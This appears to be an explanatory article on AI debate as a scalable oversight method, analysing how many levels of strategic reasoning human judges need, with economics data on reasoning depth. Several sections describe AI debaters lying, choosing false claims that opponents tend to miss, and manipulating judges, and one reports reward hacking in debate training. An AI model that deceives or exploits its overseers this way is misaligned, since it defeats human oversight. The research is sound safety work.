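# How many levels of strategic reasoning human judges can follow in AI debate

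## AI debate and levels of strategic reasoning

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning debater. The method is part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

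Strategic reasoning is reasoning about what others will do when they are reasoning too. Economists have measured it with simple games since the 1990s, and most people in those experiments reason through only one to three steps. In AI debate, a debater chooses each statement for its effect on the judge while anticipating the opponent's reply, so the judge may have to consider why the debater chose a statement to decide how much weight to give it.

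### The debate game

In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge looks at the question, answers and statements and decides who wins, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so neither can gain by helping the other fool the judge. After training, users can take a debater's opening answer without running the debate.

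Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, she resigns. Neither debater goes through prices, flight times or average temperatures. Alice may not drop Alaska halfway and propose Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beat her first answer.

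All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show to a person, and the debate follows one branch of it. Irving and colleagues argue that a single branch is still good evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best. They reason that Alice would have raised a better objection to Bali if she had one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a recent theoretical paper, gives the same intuition that debaters keep zooming in on flaws in each other's arguments until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

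Complexity theory makes the idea more exact by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm H that takes a question q and returns yes or no. On its own, H can settle only easy questions. If one AI system, Alice, may supply a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when H(q, x) returns yes for some x. This covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent, Bob, then replies with y, Alice wins if she can find an x that survives every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is almost certainly much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. In it, H applies a fixed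 test to the transcript without considering Alice's or Bob's intentions, so it is not a player in the game, and this matters a good deal for human judges.

Whether debate works with real judges depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and a system that trains by playing against copies of itself should become more honest. They say that the claim is empirical and may be true in one setting and false in another. In their first test, which involved no people, two programs argued over which digit appeared in a handwritten image, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name its false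 digit in advance, the true digit beat every false alternative on 88.9 percent of images. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the honest win rate fell to 74.4 percent.

Unlike pixels, arguments can mislead by their tone or length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote solutions, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct.

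Human judges can miss bias in a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges in an experiment suspected bias in 55 percent of the debates that the researchers had deliberately slanted and in 49 percent of those they had left alone. The central claim of debate therefore depends partly on the judge, because a refutation defeats a lie only if the judge can tell it from a bad objection to a true statement.

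### Levels of reasoning

Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the debate game. In game theory, a player's best response is the strategy that does best against what the player expects the others to do, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that equilibrium requires players to choose sensibly given their beliefs and to have correct beliefs about one another. AI debaters might approach such an equilibrium over many practice games, but people who face a game for the first time often play far from equilibrium.

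The standard demonstration is a guessing game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, seated groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom and asked each to write down a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average. In one version the fraction was two thirds.

A level-0 player does not think about the other players and picks a number at random, or one that happens to stand out. The average guess of such players is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and so guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. In general, a level-k player gives the best response to players at level k-1, which is to guess 50 × (2/3)^k. The number of these steps a person carries out is their depth of reasoning.

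The guesses get closer to 0 with each level but never reach it; a level-10 player would still guess about 0.9. Zero is the only equilibrium because, in any group that settled on positive numbers, whoever chose the highest could do better by lowering it. Nobody in Nagel's two-thirds sessions chose 0 in the first round, and the best guess would have been about 25. A player who reasoned to the equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps.

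The level-k model oddly assumes that players believe everyone else is exactly one level below them, so a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, and a level-5 player believes everyone else is at level 4. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, players still believe that nobody else thinks as far as they do, but they expect a mixture of all the lower levels and correctly judge the proportions within it. Camerer and colleagues suggest an average of 1.5 steps as a reasonable default, and their formula then gives three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. The level-3 guess is calculated the same way.

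| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model (average of 1.5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In the level-k model, players who reason more deeply have less accurate beliefs about others, because they assume everyone else reasons almost as deeply as they do. In the cognitive hierarchy model, those beliefs become more accurate with each step of reasoning, and further steps soon change the players' guesses very little. The models also differ in how people interpret what others say. A level-2 reader in the level-k model treats every speaker as a level-1 strategist, while one in the cognitive hierarchy model allows that some speakers are not strategic at all.

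### Rounds, rebuttals and nested beliefs

People might call a debate "deep" because it has many rounds, because its rebuttals answer earlier rebuttals, or because following it requires tracking who believes what about whom. These are separate quantities, and only the last is depth of reasoning in the sense used for the guessing game.

The number of rounds is how many turns each debater takes. The number of stacked rebuttals is the length of the longest chain in which each statement attacks the one before. In the holiday debate the two increase together, since Bali answers Alaska, the passport answers Bali and the expedited service answers the passport. In other formats they can differ. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave their human judges three-round debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and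 saw only the earlier rounds, so statements in the same round could not answer each other. Six statements could therefore form a chain of at most two replies, and a debater who kept adding new points would produce no chain. Kenton and colleagues tried a format of three turns (a solution, a critique and a rebuttal of the critique), which also has two replies but uses half as many statements.

The depth of a nested belief is the number of beliefs in the chain. "Ann thinks that Bob believes the passport will be late" has a depth of two. A level-2 player in the guessing game also reasons at a depth of two, because the player believes that the others believe that everyone guesses at random.

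A debate can be long and contain many nested challenges without requiring the judge to reason about what the debaters expect of each other. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob again points to the false part. If the range runs up to 2^20, about a million, a single number is left after twenty splits. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

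Length alone may still make a debate harder to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can hold only three in mind at a time. In theory such a judge can still reach the right verdict, but they concede that people judging this way might make more mistakes. Those mistakes would come from limits of memory and attention, and a judge could make them without thinking about the debaters' motives at all.

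Experiments with chess players show that these abilities can be unrelated. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) had world-class players play two kinds of game. In a "Race to 100", two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If they can add any number from 1 to 9, a player who lands on a multiple of 10 can force a win. The winning moves work against any opponent, and many of the chess players found them. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and keep the larger share of a growing pot. The equilibrium is to stop at once, but passing earns more if the other player is likely to pass too. The same experts behaved like student subjects in this game and almost never played the equilibrium. Players' performance in the race had no systematic connection with their choices in the centipede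 game.

The guessing game is the opposite of the prime-number debate, because it has one simultaneous move and no rebuttals but no upper limit on how deeply beliefs can be nested. A single statement can also involve many levels of reasoning. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the historian Baruch Halpern's rule for reading Assyrian royal annals, which is to ask what is the least the king could have done to make the boast possible. The annals can report a burnt grain field as the conquest of a territory. A reader who takes them at face value believes in the conquest, while one who considers the king's motives believes only in the burnt field. A king who expected that correction could write with it in mind, and a sharper reader could allow for that. Each of these steps adds a level of reasoning, but the text remains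 one line long. Conradie and colleagues rank speakers and listeners by such levels and suggest using the ranking in the oversight of AI systems.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, asks whether people are good enough judges for debate. It suggests that debate amplifies the judge's abilities, so that it would work above some threshold of ability and fail below it. The essay presents this as intuition and doesn't specify which abilities count. Depth of strategic reasoning is a plausible candidate, though surely not for every debate. A judge can rule correctly without considering the debaters' motives if the argument ends in a passport rule or a single prime number. But if the verdict depends on why a debater made one point and left out another, the judge needs at least a step or two of reasoning about the debater, and perhaps more if the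 debater has planned for that. It is unclear which debates people can judge if they reason only a few steps about one another.

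## What a judge has to infer about the debaters

The number of reasoning steps a judge needs depends on the rules of the debate and on how carefully the debaters choose what to say.

### Debates that end in a checkable fact

In the holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob argue over Alaska and Bali until one of them resigns, believing that nothing more would change the judge's mind. If the debate ended as soon as the judge felt sure, it might end after Bob's opening, when Bali seems obviously better, or after Alice's objection, when the judge has not yet heard of expedited passports. Because the debaters decide when to stop, they have to anticipate objections, and the judge only has to compare the two destinations in light of the last fact. If the judge can rank any pair of destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob can beat any weaker opening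 by naming a better place.

Go works the same way. A novice cannot tell whether a move is good when it comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end of the game, the novice can count the score. Each move depended on predictions about later moves, but the novice does not have to make or understand those predictions.

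The complexity results for debate have this structure too. The problems that the fast algorithm H can solve alone make up the class P. With one supporting statement, H can solve the problems in NP, and each further statement adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes leading towards PSPACE. Longer debates reach PSPACE because one can write any PSPACE question as a formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). Alice chooses the values that follow each ∃ and Bob those that follow each ∀, so the formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win.

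Suppose Alice can open with argument A or argument B, and Bob has two possible replies to each. H would rule for Alice after either reply to B, but one of the replies to A would defeat her. Alice has to think ahead to see that she should open with B. When she does, H sees only B and one reply to it, and does not need to know why she avoided A.

The judge may not have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must inspect. In one of their protocols, Alice claims that a logic circuit outputs 0 and writes down the value of every gate. If Bob accepts these values, the judge rules for Alice. Otherwise, Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, and the judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's value and the values of its inputs. This takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s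 gates, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that efficient debates can decide, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length.

Later theoretical work also treats the judge as a fixed rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgement as a function that returns yes or no to each question, regardless of which debater raised it. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) suggest treating the judge as part of the game's design, not as a player.

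Somebody still has to reason strategically before trusting the verdict. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) explains what it means for a protocol to reach a class such as PSPACE. A person who followed the right judging strategy, and knew that the AI systems were playing optimally, could trust the systems' answers to any problem in the class but might be unable to verify them. If we count only what a judge with limited time can verify, debate gets no further than NP. Trusting answers to problems in PSPACE but beyond NP therefore depends on the argument that a lying debater would have lost to a perfect opponent. The designers of a protocol can make that argument once, so judges don't have to make it in every debate.

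Real opponents are not perfect. One reader of Hubinger's post objected that no physical machine can solve problems beyond P, so nobody could build the players that the argument assumes. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on methods that use only one AI system, raises the more practical objection that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. If the opponent is weaker than the liar or misses things, the judge has to ask whether the opponent would have caught a lie.

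### Silence as a concession

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the judge relies heavily on the inference that the opponent would have caught a lie. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to point at parts of the photograph, but each can reveal only one pixel per game. Alice, the honest debater, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says that it is a blade of grass and that a dog is playing there. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win. People who played the game informally on a prototype website found lying extremely difficult.

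One pixel is enough because most claims about colour never need checking. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob can see it is brown, Bob can win by revealing it. If he reveals nothing, he in effect admits that Alice is right. A judge who considered only the revealed pixel would miss nearly everything the debate had established. To draw the right conclusion, the judge has to take one step of reasoning about Bob: he wants to win and can see the picture, so he would have exposed a false claim.

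Kovařík and Carey study simpler debates in which a judge never takes that step. The debaters can only reveal features of the world, one each per round. The judge updates correctly on every value revealed but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether ten particular features are all 1. In fact, they are. In a five-round debate, the honest debater can reveal only five of them, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge still treats the other five as coin flips, so it puts the chance that all ten are 1 at only 1/32, and the opponent wins.

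A judge who considered why the opponent had not revealed a single 0 would do much better. One 0 among the ten would have settled the question in the opponent's favour, so an opponent who could see one would have revealed it. The opponent's silence therefore proves the honest answer, and the judge needs only one step of reasoning to see this. But strategic reasoning would not help in every debate of this kind. If the question were whether an odd number of features equal 1, and there were more features than the two debaters could reveal between them, neither could settle it, so the judge could infer nothing from their silence and would need a longer debate.

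Silence is weaker evidence in a debate about ordinary questions. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), abramdemski asked users of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, what a human judge should do. Paul Christiano answered that if nobody challenges a statement while there is still time for a debate of length N, the judge should assume that its speaker could have defended it in a debate of that length. He conceded that the assumption fails early in training, before debaters have learned to challenge each other. Even later, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He wrote that the open research question is basically how much a judge can infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible in this sense.

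A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the debaters. Suppose that the judge starts by giving a claim a probability of 1/2. The opponent challenges 90 percent of false claims and also 20 percent of true ones, perhaps by mistake. A false claim then goes unchallenged 10 percent of the time and a true one 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unchallenged claim is true is

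(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

Now suppose that a lying debater chooses its false claims with care, and makes only the kind that the opponent challenges 30 percent of the time. They might concern an obscure source, or take a long time to refute. These claims go unchallenged 70 percent of the time, and the correct figure becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53.

The opponent's silence is now almost no evidence that a claim is true. A judge who does not allow for the liar's choice of claim still puts the probability that it is true at 0.89, although 47 percent of the unchallenged claims are false. To reach 0.53, the judge needs a second step of reasoning, which is to realise that the debater may have made this claim because the opponent was likely to let it pass. A challenge is also weaker evidence against a claim when liars choose carefully. It lowers the probability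 that the claim is true only to 0.40, compared with 0.18 when liars are careless.

The judge can also be too suspicious. If half of the lying debaters choose their claims carefully and the other half do not, 40 percent of false claims go unchallenged, and the probability that an unchallenged claim is true is 0.67. A judge who assumed that every liar was careful would estimate it at 0.53. As in the guessing game, a judge benefits from knowing how deeply the other players reason as well as from being able to reason deeply.

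Debaters do not have to plan any of this. If training rewards winning, false claims that opponents tend to miss will become more common. A judge could therefore learn the right correction from experience, without reasoning it out. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan for judges to practise with a fixed group of debaters on questions whose answers the experimenters know. But the correction might stop working when the debaters change. Conradie and colleagues model a listener who learns over many exchanges how a speaker's statements relate to the truth. A strategic speaker can manipulate that process and teach the listener a false relation.

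### Motives and claims about motives

Judges may also want to discount what a debater does say, because the debater benefits from being believed. This can do harm even when it is reasonable. abramdemski considers a version of debate in which one debater answers first and the other must give a different answer. If the debaters are good, the first will usually give the correct answer, so the judge knows in advance that the second is probably lying.

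abramdemski illustrates the problem with an imaginary debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater states a total and refuses to explain it. The second states a different total and gives the sums of the two halves of the list, so that the first can dispute one of them. The first declines, on the grounds that the judge trusts it more and that any explanation would only give its opponent something to attack. It wins. The judge was right to think the first debater more likely to be honest, but relying on that belief removed the debater's incentive to show its working.

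Hiding the order of the answers from the judge would help, but as abramdemski points out, the debaters might then argue about who had gone first. One debater could claim that its opponent's answer looks chosen to resemble its own. To evaluate that claim, the judge would have to think about how one debater had reacted to the other's choice. Assigning each debater a side in advance avoids the problem, at least for questions with a short list of possible answers, because it gives the judge no reason to distrust either side from the start.

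Other remarks about strategy are harder to rule out. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Bob avoids discussing cost because he expects her reply. Her remark suggests that Bob has a weak case on cost, but he may have left cost out because he had a better argument. Irving and colleagues want each debate to follow a single line of argument, and their debaters need to expose a flaw in only one of an opponent's points. Under those rules, a debater who doesn't address the remaining points isn't conceding them. In the pixel game, however, Bob's silence is informative because revealing the pixel would have won him the debate.

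Alice also gains from the remark whether or not it is true. To weigh it properly, the judge has to ask why Alice would want people to believe that Bob expects a certain reply from her, which is a longer chain of beliefs than anything in the pixel game. It is easier for the judge to ignore the remark until Alice gives the reply that Bob supposedly fears, and then assess that reply directly. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, the speaker describes judges who would take a similar approach. They would rule with confidence only if they had a fully satisfactory reason to believe an answer, even when one debater had been clearer and had answered every point. Such judges would probably leave more debates undecided.

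### Other protocols

In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer and nobody opposes it, so the judge has to work out what the consultant is leaving out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer of information thinks an event has a probability of 0.1 and the seller knows two facts about it. One fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, but both together would raise it only to 0.2. If the seller's reward depends on how far the estimate rises, the seller will reveal the persuasive fact and withhold the one that puts it in context.

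The buyer can correct for this. In the probabilities that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use, the missing fact could also have been favourable, and revealing both facts would then have raised the estimate to 0.5. A seller with favourable news would have shared it, so a buyer who knows that the seller has the missing information should treat silence as bad news and estimate 0.2. This takes one step of reasoning about the seller. If the seller has the information only half the time, the silence may be due to ignorance, and the right estimate is 0.35. A consultant could plan for such a buyer by admitting a few minor weaknesses to seem candid, and the buyer would then need another step of reasoning.

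In **single-round critique**, one AI system offers a solution, another criticises it, and the judge decides. If the critic points to a step that the judge can check, the judge needs no strategic reasoning. But criticisms can also be flawed, as Irving and colleagues note, and in this protocol nobody can respond to them. If the holiday debate had stopped after Alice's objection, the judge would have rejected Bali over a passport problem that Bob could solve.

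A critic that is trying to win will also object to correct solutions, so its objection alone means little. In the earlier calculation, an opponent who challenges every claim, true or false, leaves the judge's probability at 1/2. Kovařík and Carey observe that debaters can make bolder claims when they are certain the opponent will not get to respond. They suggest reversing the speaking order and comparing the results. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

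Amplification is closely related to debate but involves no contest. A person who cannot answer a question breaks it into smaller questions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system is then trained to give the combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions. This process does not reward the system for persuading anyone, so if training has worked as intended, the person does not have to think about the system's motives.

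The difficulty with amplification is finding good subquestions. Irving and colleagues compare it with debate using the choice of a holiday destination. If the judge can compare pairs of places, a debate can find the best one in two statements, however many there are. Amplification with the same comparisons needs about ten levels of subquestions for 1,000 destinations, because each level can only halve the number of options. They also suggest that the part of the system that asks the subquestions could be trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make amplification more like debate, where an opponent looks for mistakes.

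**Market making.** *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models together. One, the predictor, estimates what a person will believe about a question at the end of the process. The other, the adversary, produces an argument to change this prediction as much as possible. The predictor then updates its prediction, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. Once it does, the person reads all the arguments and states a belief, which the predictor learns to predict. After training, users keep only the predictor.

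Hubinger compares the prediction to a price in a market. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes. A trader with an argument that will raise the probability of yes to 0.75 can buy shares and expect a profit of 35 cents on each. A stable price should mean that no trader has an argument left that would move it much. The adversary must care only about its current move, because one that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces.

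*From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, presents it as an alternative to contests of persuasion. But in Hubinger's version, the predictor still tries to predict what a person will believe after reading arguments that an adversary selected. A comment on *AI safety via market making* shows how this can matter. Someone flips many coins, say 100, and the person must estimate how many came up heads, seeing only the coins that the adversary reveals. The person counts the visible heads and assumes that half of the hidden coins are also heads, which would be sensible if the adversary had picked coins at random. If there are 50 heads and the adversary reveals only ten of them, the estimate rises to 55. The selection no longer matters once every coin is visible, but if the process stops early, the person needs a step of strategic reasoning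 to correct for how the adversary chose the coins.

The person must also decide how far to trust the predictor. Someone who can add only two numbers at a time needs 1,023 additions to check the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, an opponent can lead the judge to an error in that sum by halving the list ten times. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves of the list, leaving the person only one addition to check. This works if the predictor is already right about shorter lists. Outside arithmetic, it may be unclear which questions are simpler, and arguments could be circular. A predictor might support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing its belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that belief by citing 8 − 5 = 2.

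Complexity theory gives little guidance about which protocol would be easiest for a human judge. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger's updated comparison, debate reaches PSPACE, while market making and a basic form of amplification reach EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains all of PSPACE. But the market-making proof assumes a person who accepts only arguments of a few fixed forms. Such a person needs no strategic reasoning and could not judge a debate about an everyday question.

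The table gives a rough minimum depth of reasoning that each protocol requires of the judge. A judge at level 0 takes statements at face value or applies a fixed test. A judge at level 1 asks why a debater spoke or stayed silent, and a judge at level 2 also considers that the debaters may have planned for that question. The numbers follow from the examples above, not from experiments.

| Protocol | What the judge does | What the judge has to infer | Required depth |
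|---|---|---|---|
| Debate that ends in a checkable fact | Checks the last step | Nothing about the debaters | 0 |
| Debate that depends on an unchallenged claim | Decides whether to accept the claim | Whether the opponent would have challenged it if it were false | 1, or 2 if liars choose claims that opponents tend to miss |
| Consultancy | Assesses a one-sided case | What the consultant left out, and why | 1, or 2 if the consultant plans for a sceptical judge |
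| Single-round critique | Weighs a solution against one objection | Whether the objection would survive a reply | 0 if the judge can check the objection, otherwise 1 |
| Amplification | Divides a question and combines the answers | Nothing about motives, if the answers are reliable | 0 |
| Market making | Reads all the arguments and states a belief | How the adversary selected its arguments | 0 if all the relevant arguments appear, otherwise at least 1 |

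## How deep people reason in strategic games

To draw a conclusion from an opponent's silence, a judge has to reason about what the opponent wants, and facing a careful liar requires a further step of reasoning. Economists have estimated how many people take such steps in simple games. The estimates vary widely, partly because researchers can't observe a person's level of reasoning directly and have to infer it from the person's choices.

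### Inferring a level from a choice

In Nagel's two-thirds guessing game, a level-1 player guesses 33.3 and a level-2 player guesses 22.2, so guesses near those numbers suggest one and two steps of reasoning. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) points out that guesses in Nagel's sessions clustered near the predictions for levels 1, 2 and 3, and that these clusters moved when she changed the fraction. Equilibrium play with random mistakes would not produce that pattern.

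A single guess can still come from more than one line of reasoning. Suppose a player notices that two thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so nobody should guess higher. If she then expects the other guesses to be spread evenly from 0 to 66.7, she expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2. This is the level-2 guess, but she has reached it without imagining a level-1 player.

The count also depends on where the reasoning starts. A guess of 22.2 is two steps from 50, the average of random numbers between 0 and 100. But it is one step for a player who expects unreflective people to average 33.3, and three for a player who expects them to average 75. Most studies assume random choice at level 0 because it is convenient and applies to any game.

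A player who stops at a low level may be able to reason further. Someone who could easily work out the level-5 guess may stop at level 1 because she expects the others not to think at all. Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, note that most experiments cannot distinguish limited ability from low expectations of other players. They also report that studies rarely find levels above 3.

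### The Poisson formula

The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues describes a whole population with one number. The share of people at level k is

f(k) = e^(−t) t^k / k!

where t is the average number of steps, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! equals 1). Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution. Camerer and colleagues justify it by the limits of working memory. A player at any level has to do all the calculations of the levels below and then some more, so fewer people should go on at each step. In the formula, level k is t/k times as common as level k−1. When t is 1.5, there are three level-2 players for every four at level 1, and one level-3 player for every two at level 2.

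Since a level-k player expects to meet only lower levels, the share of the others that she believes to be at a lower level h is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)).

The table applies both formulas to the two-thirds game with t = 1.5.

| Level | Share of people | What the player believes about the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Nothing | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | All at level 0 | 33.3 |
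| 2 | 25% | 40% at level 0, 60% at level 1 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 28% at level 0, 41% at level 1, 31% at level 2 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | A mixture of all lower levels | 22.8 or slightly less |

On these figures, 44 percent of people reach level 2 or more and 19 percent reach level 3 or more. How we read an individual guess depends heavily on the model. A level-2 player guesses 26.7 in the cognitive hierarchy model but 22.2 in the level-k model. Someone who guesses 22 therefore looks like a two-step reasoner under level-k but one of the deepest reasoners in the population under cognitive hierarchy.

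Camerer and colleagues estimated t for each set of guesses by finding the value at which the model's average guess matched the actual average. Over 24 sets of guesses, the estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, and they differed greatly between groups of people. The last column below converts some of the estimates into shares with the Poisson formula.

| Group | Number of people | Average guess | Estimated t | Implied share at level 2 or more |
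|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 88% |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 77% |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 48% |
| German students in Nagel's experiment | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 30% |
| People of about 80 | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 30% |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 26% |

The newspaper readers chose to enter, which probably explains part of their high score. The estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise. For the chief executives, the 90 percent confidence interval for t runs from 0.3 to 1.8, so the share at level 2 or more could be from 4 to 54 percent.

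Camerer and colleagues use a default t of 1.5 because values between 1 and 2 can explain the results of nearly 100 games. Populations within that range can differ considerably. If t is 1, 26 percent of people reach level 2 or higher and 8 percent reach level 3 or higher. If t is 2, the shares are 59 and 32 percent.

The estimates for some games fall outside the range. The estimate is 0.73 for a game in which players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In guessing games where the target is 1.1 or 1.3 times the average, the estimates are close to 0, apparently because players do not realise that they should choose very high numbers.

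The most relevant exception for AI debate is the signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other has to infer from the first player's actions. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data from these games with estimates of t below 1. They suggest that inferring what a signal reveals about its sender takes more working memory than comparing payoffs. A debate judge faces a similar task, so the default of 1.5 may be too high. With t below 1, fewer than 26 percent of people would reach level 2.

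The Poisson shape seems to matter less than the value of t. When Camerer and colleagues let the share of players at each level vary freely, the fit hardly improved in four of the five data sets they examined.

### Following one person through many games

Researchers can learn more about individuals if each person plays several games. In *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), Stahl and Wilson used symmetric games with three options for each player. They defined five types of player who differ in what they expect others to do and in how well they identify the best option given those expectations. They also tested for a type whose expectations are correct.

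The levels of reasoning that researchers find can depend heavily on which types of player they include in their analysis. Costa-Gomes and Crawford recount that Stahl and Wilson first found many level-1 and level-2 players when they analyzed an earlier experiment. For their 1995 paper, Stahl and Wilson added a "worldly" type, who expects a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. In data from a closely related experiment, this type almost completely replaced level 2. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that this was a mistake, and they found no sign of a substantial worldly group among their own subjects.

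The estimate also depends on which games are included. When Camerer and colleagues fitted a single value of t to Stahl and Wilson's games, the estimate was 0 because many people in three of the games had chosen the equilibrium option, which the model cannot reach in any number of steps. Without those three games, the estimate was 1.54.

With only three options per game, several types often choose the same one. Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed their experiment to avoid this. Each of 88 students at the University of California, San Diego, played 16 guessing games, with a new partner each time and no feedback until the end. In each game, a player had a lower and an upper limit and a target, and she earned more the closer her guess was to the product of her target and her partner's guess.

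For example, suppose a player has limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7, and her partner has limits of 100 and 900. At level 1, she expects her partner to guess at random, which averages 500, so she guesses 350. At level 2, she expects her partner to reason at level 1. If the partner's target is 1.5, she expects a guess of 1.5 times 400, the midpoint of her own limits, or 600, so she guesses 420. The next table gives her guess under four rules for two possible partner targets.

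| Rule | Partner's target is 1.3 | Partner's target is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 350 | 350 |
| Level 2 | 364 | 420 |
| Level 3 | 318.5 | 367.5 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 500 |

When the product of the two players' targets is below 1, repeated best responses push guesses down until they hit a limit, and when it is above 1, they push guesses up. If a change in the partner's target raises the product from 0.91 to 1.05, the equilibrium guess therefore jumps from the lower limit to the upper one. A level-1 player's guess stays the same because she ignores her partner's target. Over 16 games, each rule produces a sequence of guesses that a player would be very unlikely to make by accident.

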